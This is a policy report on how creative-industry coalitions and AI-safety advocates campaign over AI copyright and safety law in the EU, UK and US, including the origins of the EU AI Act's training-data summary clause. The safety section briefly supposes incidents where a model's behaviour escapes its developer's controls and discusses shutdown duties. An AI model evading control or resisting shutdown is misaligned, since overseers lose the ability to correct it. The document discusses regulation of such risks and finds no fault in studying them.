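# Creative-industry coalitions and the making of AI law in the UK, the EU and the US

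## What creative groups and safety advocates want from AI law

Since chatbots and image generators became widely used in late 2022, two sets of campaigners have pressed for AI laws in the EU, the UK and the US. Rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyright or a related right (authors, record labels, publishers, film studios), want control over how AI developers use their work. They mostly lobby through creative coalitions, which are alliances of rightsholders, news publishers, unions or artists' groups that campaign under one name or one set of principles. Safety advocates, a looser collection of groups and individuals, want laws against severe harms from advanced AI, such as misuse that causes mass casualties or loss of human control.

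Creative groups and safety advocates lobby the same legislators about the same companies, but the legal setting differs in the EU, the UK and the US. The EU adopted a comprehensive statute, the AI Act of 2024, so both have argued over one text and its implementing rules. The UK has no AI act, so campaigners seek amendments to bills on related subjects. In the US, states have passed laws while Congress has stalled, and there is also a dispute over preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject.

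### How a generative model uses copyrighted works

Training data are the text, images, sound and video that developers use to build an AI model. A general-purpose AI model (the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot) needs billions of these items. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what happens to them at each stage.

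The developer first acquires the material. Developers license some of it. The forum site Reddit, for example, has agreed to let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Much of the rest comes from the open web through crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy pages. Third parties often do the collecting. Common Crawl stores copies of billions of pages, while LAION, an image collection, holds only captions and links to pictures on other sites. The Pile, a combined dataset, included Books3, a set of pirated books that now figures in several American lawsuits.

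The developer then cleans the data by removing duplicates and harmful or low-quality items, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a number. In pre-training, a program gives the model the start of a sentence and the model predicts the next word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another, to make the right word more likely. For many image models, the program adds noise to pictures, the model estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the weights according to how closely the cleaned picture matches the original. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, often with people ranking the model's answers.

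Many products also use works after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot responds to a user's question by searching the web or a private document store and basing its answer on the documents it retrieves.

Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but not its facts, ideas or methods. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes the copies developers make while training a model from any copy the finished model holds and any it generates for a user. The legal question at each stage is therefore whether somebody has copied expression, and the law may permit one of these kinds of copy and forbid another.

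Copying during training is the easiest kind to prove, because downloading and cleaning a dataset of protected works involves copying them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, and note that the defendants admit this copying but argue that it is lawful.

It is much harder to say whether the finished model contains a copy. Google told the UK government that its models are not databases and store only "learned relationships" between tokens. But models sometimes memorise training data. The UK government gives the example of a cartoon mouse that appears in many different pictures. Even if the developer deletes every exact duplicate picture, the model may still learn to reproduce the mouse. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which researchers extracted passages of books from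 models word for word, or nearly so.

In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, and the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the agency Getty Images. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court saw the lyrics in ChatGPT's output, while the London court had no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained Getty's pictures. The London court accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

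Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where a user can easily extract it. The question matters because, if the weights contain a copy, every download of the model makes another one. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these suits, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

### When a developer needs a licence

In the UK, the EU and the US, copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies, and the governing law is that of the country where the copying happens. The large AI firms told the UK government that they train outside the UK, usually in the US, so whether they need a British novelist's permission depends a good deal on US courts.

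American copyright law has no specific exception for data analysis. Courts instead decide case by case whether a use qualifies for the fair use defence, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the work; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for AI training, in suits against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm.

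The first appeals court to rule reached the opposite conclusion. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries from its rival Thomson Reuters (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling gives rightsholders only limited support, because the court's reasoning is under seal and Ross's product did not generate new content. A larger test is pending in New York. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were awaiting a ruling there.

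The briefs in the New York case show that the two sides disagree mainly about licensing and pirated copies. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American rightsholders' organisation, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist, so unlicensed training takes sales from them. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licensing content at internet scale is impossible and that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. Both may be right about different data, since news archives, picture libraries and record catalogues have an owner who can sign a contract, whereas most of the billions of scattered web pages do not. The Copyright Alliance also wants a developer's knowing use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against fair use, but Sag would count it only so far as it bears on market harm.

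EU law settles more in advance through a text and data mining exception, which allows copying of protected works for automated analysis without a licence. The directive behind it, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), defines such mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. The user must have lawful access to the works. One version of the exception covers scientific research. The general version, which covers commercial developers, has an opt-out, meaning that developers may use works for training unless the rightsholder has objected. For online works, the objection must be machine-readable.

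Legislators passed the directive in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, and rightsholders have disputed that it covers generative AI. Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded in November 2026 that it generally does, though he thought the training question hypothetical in the case at hand, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google. His view does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He was more favourable to publishers on retrieval. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised that a chatbot's provider may infringe when the chatbot fetches a news article and reproduces its wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original.

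UK copyright law has only narrow exceptions relevant to AI training, for temporary copies and non-commercial research, so commercial training in the UK normally needs a licence. In 2024 the government proposed a broad exception with an opt-out for rights holders, but it met so much resistance that ministers no longer prefer it.

A copyright exception with an opt-out lets developers use a work unless its author objects, whereas a licensing rule requires them to get permission first. The opt-out therefore leaves authors with the work of refusing. According to *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026), they must find every place their work appears online, deal with a different mechanism on each site and system, and pay for enforcement. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on dozens of fan sites cannot put a machine-readable objection on any of them.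 Large publishers can object more easily because they run their own websites, though Aplin and colleagues doubt that even they can bargain with the major developers on equal terms.

### The creative side's demands

In *Time to ACCCT*, Bennett, Collomosse and colleagues (2025) propose a copyright framework built on access, control, consent, compensation and transparency. The last four are roughly what creative coalitions ask for, while access is mainly what developers want.

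Creative groups' first demand is consent. In its *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, the Human Artistry Campaign calls on developers to license all the content they train on, including the content used to train any ready-made model they adopt, and on governments to create no new copyright exemptions for AI. In Britain, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition takes the same position. Its *Written evidence (AIC0001)* to a House of Lords committee describes it as a group of over 70 rightsholders, AI businesses and creative organisations. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that when ministers proposed an opt-out, the coalition replied that developers should be responsible for seeking permission.

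Payment follows from consent, because a rightsholder who can refuse permission can also set a price for it. The coalition's founding *Principles and Statement* describe a licensing market that can flourish only if developers respect copyright. But rightsholders can do little with a right to consent or payment if they cannot find out whether a developer has used their work. Creative groups therefore also want input transparency, which means that developers disclose what data they used to train a model and how they obtained them. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and a publisher has little means of showing that from outside. Most respondents to the UK government's consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources. Technology companies accepted the principle but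 preferred high-level commitments led by industry.

Creative groups also want protection from digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. Copyright helps little because a voice or a face is not a work, and the UK government concedes that existing British law does not cover some cases. The Human Artistry Campaign asks for consent and market-rate payment for each specific use. Many creative groups also want output labelling, the marking of content as made by AI, which has met less resistance than their other demands, at least in principle.

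### The safety side's demands

Safety advocates focus on the harm that frontier models, the most capable AI models, might do or help people do. They want models tested before release to find out, for example, whether they would give real help to someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Some want developers to run these tests under a published plan. Others want outside evaluators or a government body to run them, because companies have an incentive to be lenient when testing their own models.

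Safety transparency means that developers disclose their risk assessments, test results, safeguards and incidents. Incident reports matter most after release, when a developer may discover stolen model weights, serious misuse or behaviour that escaped its controls. Officials who hear of one such event can warn other developers, as aviation regulators do after a near miss.

Liability would make a developer pay for severe harm that it could have prevented, giving it a reason to guard even against dangers no regulator has foreseen. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and compensation arrives too late for the victims. This is largely why safety advocates also want a power to stop a model, through a regulator's order or a duty on the developer. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them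 down. Such a duty works for a model on the developer's own computers, but does much less once the developer has published the weights and other people hold copies.

Rightsholders already have a property right they can sue on, so much of what they want is the means to enforce existing law and a block on new exceptions to it. Safety advocates have no such right, and the harm they fear would fall on the public at large and may not have happened yet, so they need new legal duties and usually someone to enforce them. Szpunar remarked in the introduction to his opinion that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications, and most of the safety agenda lies outside that fraction.

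### Two kinds of transparency

Copyright and safety disclosures serve different readers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A photographer or a newspaper's lawyer reads it to judge whether a work is likely to be among the data, and whether to object, ask for a licence or sue. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Officials use these reports, which are exempt from public records requests, to decide whether the public is in danger.

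Creative groups and safety advocates need different information from AI developers. A list of every book and web page in a training set would not show whether the model can help to design a weapon, and an incident report would not help a novelist who wants to be paid. A legislature can therefore pass a transparency law that gives one side all the disclosure it wants without giving the other side anything it needs.

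The two groups' demands partly overlap, because safety researchers also want to know what a model was trained on. They may want to check whether the developer filtered out dangerous technical material, or whether test questions leaked into the training data and inflated the model's scores. Aplin and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about the datasets developers use for training, testing and benchmarking. A disclosure rule covering all three could serve both publishers and safety evaluators, if its drafters considered the needs of both.

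### Allies, rivals and separate tracks

Two groups are allies when they back the same bill, amendment or implementing rule. They are rivals when one group's demand takes time, votes or content away from the other's. Otherwise, they are on separate tracks.

Creative groups and safety advocates can be allies on one AI bill and rivals on the next. If a legislator adds a training-data disclosure clause to a frontier safety bill, and record labels and safety groups both sign letters supporting the amended bill, they are allies on it. If developers fight the clause so hard that the sponsor gives up incident reporting to keep a majority, the groups are rivals, even if they are on friendly terms. If the clause goes into its own bill without setting back any safety measure, they are neither. The groups can also be both allies and rivals on a single bill, when their joint support wins votes but a concession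 to one side removes something the other needed.

Alliances between creative groups and safety advocates are easy to document because letters, testimony and lists of signatories are public. Rivalry is harder to prove, because a copyright dispute and a delay to a safety bill can fall in the same months by coincidence. There has to be some sign that the dispute took up time the bill needed, lost it votes or led to cuts in its text. Legislators seldom record why a bill was delayed, and the ministers, sponsors and lobbyists who offer explanations usually have a stake in them.

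## Who the coalitions are and where they divide

Most creative coalitions bring together organisations that existed long before generative AI, so the same names recur on their open letters and lists of supporters. The Authors Guild, for instance, belongs to the Human Artistry Campaign and also signs other groups' letters in its own name. Because memberships overlap, member counts are a poor guide to how many people support a demand.

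### The main coalitions

The Human Artistry Campaign launched in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, with more than 40 member organisations, according to RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023). Its members included the RIAA, which is the trade association of American record labels, the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey, since athletes also earn money from their likenesses. By May 2025 the campaign counted more than 180 organisations in 34 countries.

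Besides licences and consent, the campaign's seven principles call for developers to keep complete records of the works, performances and likenesses they use, and for copyright to protect only what humans create. The copyright rule would restrict some of the campaign's own members, because a label could not hold copyright in a song generated entirely by machine.

Britain's Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched on 16 December 2024, a day before the government opened its consultation on an opt-out. The Bookseller's *Newly formed Creative Rights in AI Coalition urges government to protect copyright* put its membership at more than 30 organisations, and a year later the coalition had over 70. Its three principles are a licensing market, transparency and economic growth. In evidence to the House of Lords, the coalition asked for a statement that any model deployed in the UK must comply with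 UK copyright law in its training, even if the training happens abroad, as it often does with large developers.

Creativity Works!, which focuses on the EU institutions, calls itself the leading coalition of Europe's cultural and creative sectors. In 2025 it accused the European Commission of undermining the AI Act's copyright provisions. In Washington, two permanent trade bodies took up AI as one issue among many. The Copyright Alliance, founded in 2007, represents copyright owners of all kinds. The News/Media Alliance, which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, took its present form in a 2022 merger.

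The Creators Coalition on AI, launched in Hollywood in December 2025, began as a group of individuals. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) counted 18 founders and more than 500 signatories, from actors and directors to crew. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists the coalition's four concerns: consent and pay for training data, jobs, safeguards against deepfakes and misuse, and the place of human creativity. FutureParty reported that the coalition would begin as an advisory council for studios, guilds and productions.

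The Creators Coalition is linked to wider campaigns on technology through one of its founders, who also co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit. But while safety advocates worry about both AI companies and the technology itself, another of the coalition's founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said the threat came from the business practices of big AI companies, not from generative AI.

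### How they turn resources into influence

Creative coalitions usually open their case with the size of their industries. In its manifesto, Creativity Works! (2024) cites the EU's intellectual property office to say that the cultural and creative sectors account for 6.9% of EU GDP, and adds that 17 million people work in them "directly and indirectly". Techzine's *European creative sector slams AI code of conduct* reported that creative groups had used nearly the same share to rank themselves above the pharmaceutical, car and high-tech industries.

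In an open letter, Creativity Works! (2025) gave the 6.9% figure alongside a contribution of €253 billion a year, but the two numbers do not match. FERA, the federation of European screen directors, identifies €253 billion as the sector's value added, the part of an industry's output that counts towards GDP. EU GDP was about €14 trillion in 2019, so €253 billion would be about 1.8% of it, while 6.9% would be nearly €1 trillion.

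Creative FED (2026), another creative-sector body, claims that the sector accounts for 4.4% of GDP and 7.9 million jobs. According to FERA's newsletter, the 4.4% is the sector's turnover divided by GDP. This exaggerates the sector's share, because turnover counts the same money each time it passes between firms and GDP does not.

Definitions probably account for most of the remaining gap. Studies of copyright industries commonly include software. So does the UK government's definition of the creative industries, which British campaigners use when they say the sector is worth more than £100 billion a year. Some of the programmers in these totals may work for the AI companies that the coalitions are lobbying against. The sector is large on any of these measures, but 1.8% is a better guide than 6.9% to how much of the economy depends on books, music, film and news.

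Collecting famous signatures costs campaigns less than commissioning economic research and attracts more coverage. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had led the audio division of the AI company Stability AI and resigned over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement against unlicensed AI training. Its signers included the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon (The Art Newspaper, 2024). In January 2026 hundreds of American creators signed the Human Artistry Campaign's declaration, which used the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation" (Complete Music Update, *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech*, 2026).

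Campaigners can use polls to claim support beyond their signatories. For the British coalition's launch, YouGov and the campaign group Reset Tech surveyed 2,149 adults. AOP's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright* (2024) reported that 72% wanted AI companies to pay royalties for training data and 80% wanted them to publish all the information on which they had trained their models. These majorities do not show that people would change their vote over the issue. The coalition also supplied a template letter to MPs, and sending it is a better test of commitment than answering a survey because it takes some effort.

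News publishers can campaign in their own pages, while other lobbies have to buy or earn coverage. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the UK consultation, national and regional newspapers across Britain replaced their usual front pages with the same "Make It Fair" cover. SiliconANGLE reported that the British coalition already included the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Telegraph. Ministers therefore could not dismiss the protest as partisan. However, readers were getting much of their news about the dispute from companies with a financial interest in it. Ministers later dropped their preference for an opt-out, but musicians, authors and peers were also protesting, so the covers' separate effect is unknown.

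### Studios against performers

Film studios want AI developers to get consent before using their films. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wants studios to get consent before using performers' digital replicas, and in 2024 it sponsored two California bills that would require this. The union had struck for 118 days the year before, partly over AI, and its new contract already required consent for replicas.

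AB 2602 concerned living performers who sign away rights to their replicas in broad contract clauses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, said it would oppose the bill unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024). The association objected that the bill would override a contract that the studios and the union had just negotiated.

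The committee met most of its requests, partly by copying wording from that contract. The amended bill required a clause to give a "reasonably specific description" of a replica's uses, rather than to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". By July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) listed the RIAA among the supporters and no opponents. The studios' association then told OPB that it was neutral (*A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor*, 2024).

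The compromise left gaps. Under the July text, even a vague clause that replaced a performer's work with a replica was void only if the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains with SAG-AFTRA over commercials, noted that producers might still be able to turn away actors who refuse to be replicated.

The studios fought harder over AB 1836, which requires consent from a dead performer's estate and sets damages of at least $10,000. The draft exempted satire, news and biography, but only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment", the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. The studios' association argued that this phrase cancelled the exemptions, because a filmmaker would have to win a constitutional argument before using them. The association still opposed the bill in July, according to the California Senate Judiciary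 Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Those two groups usually oppose the studios on copyright.

The bill's author agreed to delete the phrase and to allow some fictionalisation in biographical films. The studios had narrowed both bills by the time the governor signed them on 17 September 2024. KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) still reported that the studios' association had opposed the legislation. That fits AB 1836, but not AB 2602, whose author had publicly thanked the association for its feedback.

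### Record labels against artists

Musicians and record labels agree that AI companies need permission to use music, but they disagree about who may give it. Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new platform. The next day, the Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, asked about the deal's terms. Its founder, Irving Azoff, said in MusicRadar's *We've seen this before* that people talk about partnership but artists tend to end up "on the sidelines with scraps". Warner Music Group made similar deals with Udio and its competitor Suno in November 2025.

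Thirty-one organisations of artists, songwriters and managers jointly complained on 22 June 2026, in the European Music Managers Alliance's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026), that labels and publishers were telling artists on existing contracts that they would be included in AI uses by default, and were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. The signatories called for specific consent, the freedom to refuse without penalty, and a clear statement of how the artist, the label and the AI company would share the revenue.

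A label normally controls the copyright in a recording, so it can argue that it needs nobody else's permission to license the recording. The signatories replied that artists still hold moral, image and personality rights, and neighbouring rights in their performances. The scope of those rights depends on the country and the contract, and they are generally weaker in the US than in much of Europe. *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (Complete Music Update, 2026) reports that the largest labels have promised to ask artists before cloning their voices, but not before licensing their recordings for AI training.

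The IFPI, which represents the recorded music industry worldwide, responded by pointing to theft by technology companies and the labels' lawsuits against them, but did not address default opt-ins. Just over two weeks earlier, the American Federation of Musicians had sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without payment or credit, as Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reported. The federation, the Music Artists Coalition, the IFPI and the RIAA were all founding members of the Human Artistry Campaign.

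This dispute matters for AI law because input transparency rules may inform only the rightsholder. If a developer has to tell a record label which songs it used, the songwriter and the session musician learn nothing unless the label passes the information on. Musicians therefore want disclosure from labels, much as labels want it from developers.

### Publishers that license and publishers that sue

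News publishers differ over whether to license their work to AI companies or sue them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, while the Financial Times and the Guardian have licensed their journalism to it. Publishers that have chosen differently still join the same alliances. The Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media includes Disney, the New York Times, Condé Nast and Adobe, according to the University of Georgia's *New AI Content Coalition ARIAM Launches With Disney, NYT, Adobe*. Condé Nast has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and Adobe sells its own generative AI tools.

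Licensing and litigation can also support each other. Universal and Warner sued first and licensed afterwards, and every new licence strengthens the market-harm argument of the publishers still in court. Music Business Worldwide cites a study in which the consultancy WPI Economics counted 274 commercial licences between rightsholders and AI developers across the creative sectors as of 2026. But a publisher with a licence has less need for a disclosure law, because it already knows that the developer uses its work. Photographers and small publishers, whom developers seldom approach, have the most to gain from such a law.

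### The letters to Australia

Creative coalitions also lobby foreign governments. In October 2025 Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception, and British campaigners promptly recommended the decision to the House of Lords as a model. A year later, Australian ministers were considering other ways to give developers access to works. One was a safe harbour for companies that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. Another was extended collective licensing, in which one body licenses a whole class of works, including those of owners who never joined it. A third was a statutory licence, which replaces the owner's right to refuse with a right to be paid.

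On 19 October 2026 about 60 signatories wrote to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026). They included the Copyright Alliance, the RIAA, the IFPI, the Authors Guild, several British bodies and publishers' associations from Argentina, Hungary and Poland. Only two signatories had Australia in their names. Songwriters of North America signed alongside the record labels' associations, although it had protested against the labels in June. In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose member organisations cover film, music, publishing and news, sent its own letter.

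Foreign groups care because developers could move their training to any rich country that allowed it without a licence, and the October signatories warned that Australia could become a place "to launder infringement worldwide". They also argued that the proposals would break copyright treaties and Australia's trade agreement with the US. This gives American groups a reason to involve their own government. But neither letter proves the breaches it alleges, and Australia had not yet published a bill.

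The Digital Creators Coalition supported its case by naming governments that had considered weaker copyright for AI training and then declined to enact it, including the UK's. British campaigners had cited Australia in the same way eleven months earlier. Campaigners can cite each country that refuses an exception when they lobby in another, so they have good reason to oppose exceptions in every country.

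### The case for fair use

The main American coalition on the other side is Re:Create. Its members include the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons and Mozilla, as well as two technology trade bodies, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

Re:Create argues for what it calls balanced copyright, in which fair use lets people quote, search and study works without the owner's permission. In August 2026 its writer Brandon Butler argued that, without fair use, even research into AI's effect on the market for creative work would create liability of up to $2 billion. Liability can reach that size because American law can award damages for each infringed work, and a study may copy thousands. The coalition has also warned that proposed bans on "stealth bots", crawlers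 that disguise themselves, would put journalists in danger.

The British coalition cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which pays at least $3,000 a title, as evidence that rightsholders are winning in the US, but Re:Create advises against reading much into it. Re:Create is right about the law, because a settlement sets no precedent and this one compensated authors for pirated copies, after the judge had accepted that the training itself was fair use. The British coalition is right, though, that a settlement of that size gives developers a reason to buy licences.

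Technology companies would save money if Re:Create won, but libraries and researchers would have reason to defend fair use even if no AI company existed. A strict licensing rule could also favour the largest developers, which can afford to pay every major publisher.

### Why rightsholders organised quickly

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing for it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A record company that could lose millions will pay for a lobbyist anyway, but a member of the public who would be slightly safer under a new law probably will not.

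The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to regulation, asking whether the costs and benefits of a rule fall on a few people or on many. Copyright rules for AI impose large costs on a few developers and bring large benefits to a limited number of rightsholders, so Wilson's scheme predicts a contest between organised interests. Safety rules impose costs on the same developers but spread the benefits across the public. Wilson expected such rules to pass only when a skilled campaigner or a scandal mobilised people who would otherwise stay quiet.

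The history of the creative coalitions mostly fits Olson's theory. The Human Artistry Campaign formed within months because its members already had staff, budgets and lobbyists. Individual artists, who are more numerous and poorer, objected publicly to the labels' deals only once those deals were under way. SAG-AFTRA organised well despite its size, but Olson explained that unions can offer members benefits that outsiders do not get, such as contracts and legal help.

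Olson also explains why rivals can lobby together. Companies in one industry compete for customers, but a favourable law benefits all of them, so they welcome every ally in the legislature. Labels and artists behave this way when they campaign together against unlicensed training and then fight over the licence fees.

Olson's theory explains individual campaigners less well. Newton-Rex gathered signatures with only a one-sentence statement and a website, and the Creators Coalition on AI attracted hundreds of people before it had an office or a programme. Safety advocates have also organised, often with money from philanthropists, who do not need a financial stake in the outcome. The theory is therefore better at predicting that rightsholders will have a head start than that other groups will stay silent.

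An organised group can also support a wider cause. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Lords that transparency matters for AI safety testing as well as copyright, and suggested that the government consider transparency as part of a future AI bill. But the coalition wanted ministers to rule out a copyright exception first.

Citing warnings of existential threats from AI, authors' organisations from the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand launched an ethical AI charter in October 2026, asking publishers, agents and prize bodies to use generative AI responsibly. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) reports that the head of Britain's Society of Authors urged the government to regulate AI to protect its citizens' safety, and acknowledged that the charter would not solve the larger threats.

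## How a copyright duty entered the EU AI Act

The AI Act had no copyright duty when the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The draft regulated AI much as the EU regulates machinery or toys, sorting systems by their intended use and placing most requirements on uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. To become law, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament was still drafting its position, so it could take chatbots into account.

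### Parliament's clause

In late April 2023, Reuters reported that members of the European Parliament wanted companies to disclose the copyrighted material behind tools such as ChatGPT. It described the clause as "a late addition drawn up within the past two weeks", as quoted in TechYes' *Eu ai act disclose copyright training data report*. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, had quoted a version that required only a summary. By May, the committee text, which the law firm Freshfields reproduced, required a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

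Parliament adopted that wording on 14 June. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which prints the Commission's proposal beside each amendment, lists no corresponding Commission text for this one. Parliament passed the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary.

The clause was a small part of a new Article 28b on foundation models, Parliament's term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts. Every provider of a foundation model would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, for example by involving independent experts. Providers would also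 have had to ensure an appropriate level of "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how far a system lets people correct it.

Providers of generative AI also had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, guard against illegal output, and publish a summary of their use of "training data protected under copyright law". Parliament's safety duties therefore covered more models than its copyright duty did, and neither exempted open-source models.

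The copyright clause was hard to comply with. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so a developer with billions of web pages cannot easily tell which ones are protected. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free licences, still called the summary required by the clause a potentially sensible way to help rightsholders who want to opt out (*European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act*, 2023).

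During the final negotiations, twelve European associations of music companies, publishers, film producers, picture agencies and authors' societies signed a joint letter, GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, because they wanted much more than Parliament's clause. They called the clause "a first step in the right direction" and asked for detailed records of every protected work and the basis on which the developer had obtained it. If a developer failed to keep records, they wanted the law to presume that it had used the work, which would have moved the burden of proof in lawsuits to the developer.

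### The fight over foundation models

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final version of an EU law in closed meetings called trilogues. Shortly before the trilogue of 24 October 2023, Creative Commons and Communia, an association that defends the public domain, published a statement with other civil society groups. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) supported transparency and a "balanced and tailored approach" to foundation models. The groups spoke for people who use knowledge as well as for creators, so their interest in copyright differed from that of the record labels and publishers.

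On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that would have removed binding rules on foundation models from the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments wanted a code of conduct instead. Euractiv's account, republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023), called this "mandatory self-regulation" and reported that the dispute put the whole Act at risk. Parliament's copyright summary requirement applied to providers of foundation models, so the paper threatened it along with the safety duties.

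Creative groups responded within five days. On 23 November about fifteen organisations representing journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters issued a statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. In the statement, published as CIAM's *Europe's creative community urges EU policymakers to put transparency back*, they said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace obligations with "light touch self-regulation". Four days later, technology trade associations, which were lobbying in the other direction, complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposed rules on foundation models had unclear scopes and definitions.

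The creators' statement defended binding rules on foundation models in general, not only on copyright, but its specific requests were narrower. It called for disclosure of training data, proof that developers had trained their models lawfully, and labels on AI output. It also warned that AI content could spread misinformation. It did not mention model testing, risk assessment or incident reports.

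Authors' and performers' groups had taken a broader view in April. In *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), they said that the proposals under discussion were not "anywhere near enough to protect the digital ecosystem and society at large". They wanted rules across the whole life of a generative AI product, with a particular focus on the companies that build foundation models. The requests in the letter from labels, publishers and producers all concern protected works. Creative workers sell their labour and depend on their voices and reputations, so they have more to fear from AI than unlicensed copying, while companies that own catalogues can concentrate on copyright.

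Safety advocates needed the foundation-model rules for their own reasons. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI since before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 its interests coincided with those of the creative groups because neither could get what it wanted from a voluntary code. However, the creators' statements came only from creative organisations and argued for different clauses.

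### How the wording changed

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the night of 8 December, after 38 hours of talks. In *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, compared Parliament's clause with a leaked text from that week. He was broadly pleased with the result.

The summary now covered "the content used for training", whatever its legal status, instead of "training data protected under copyright law". Providers therefore did not need to separate protected works from free ones, a task Keller considered unworkable. The new wording also brought in material unrelated to copyright, such as personal data and public-domain text. Rightsholders had asked for records of protected works, so the change did more to answer the clause's critics than to satisfy its supporters.

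Negotiators also required providers to follow "a template provided by the AI Office", the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Legislators had agreed that the summary should be detailed enough but had not agreed what that meant, and the template left officials to decide. Rightsholders and developers later fought over the template and the accompanying code of practice.

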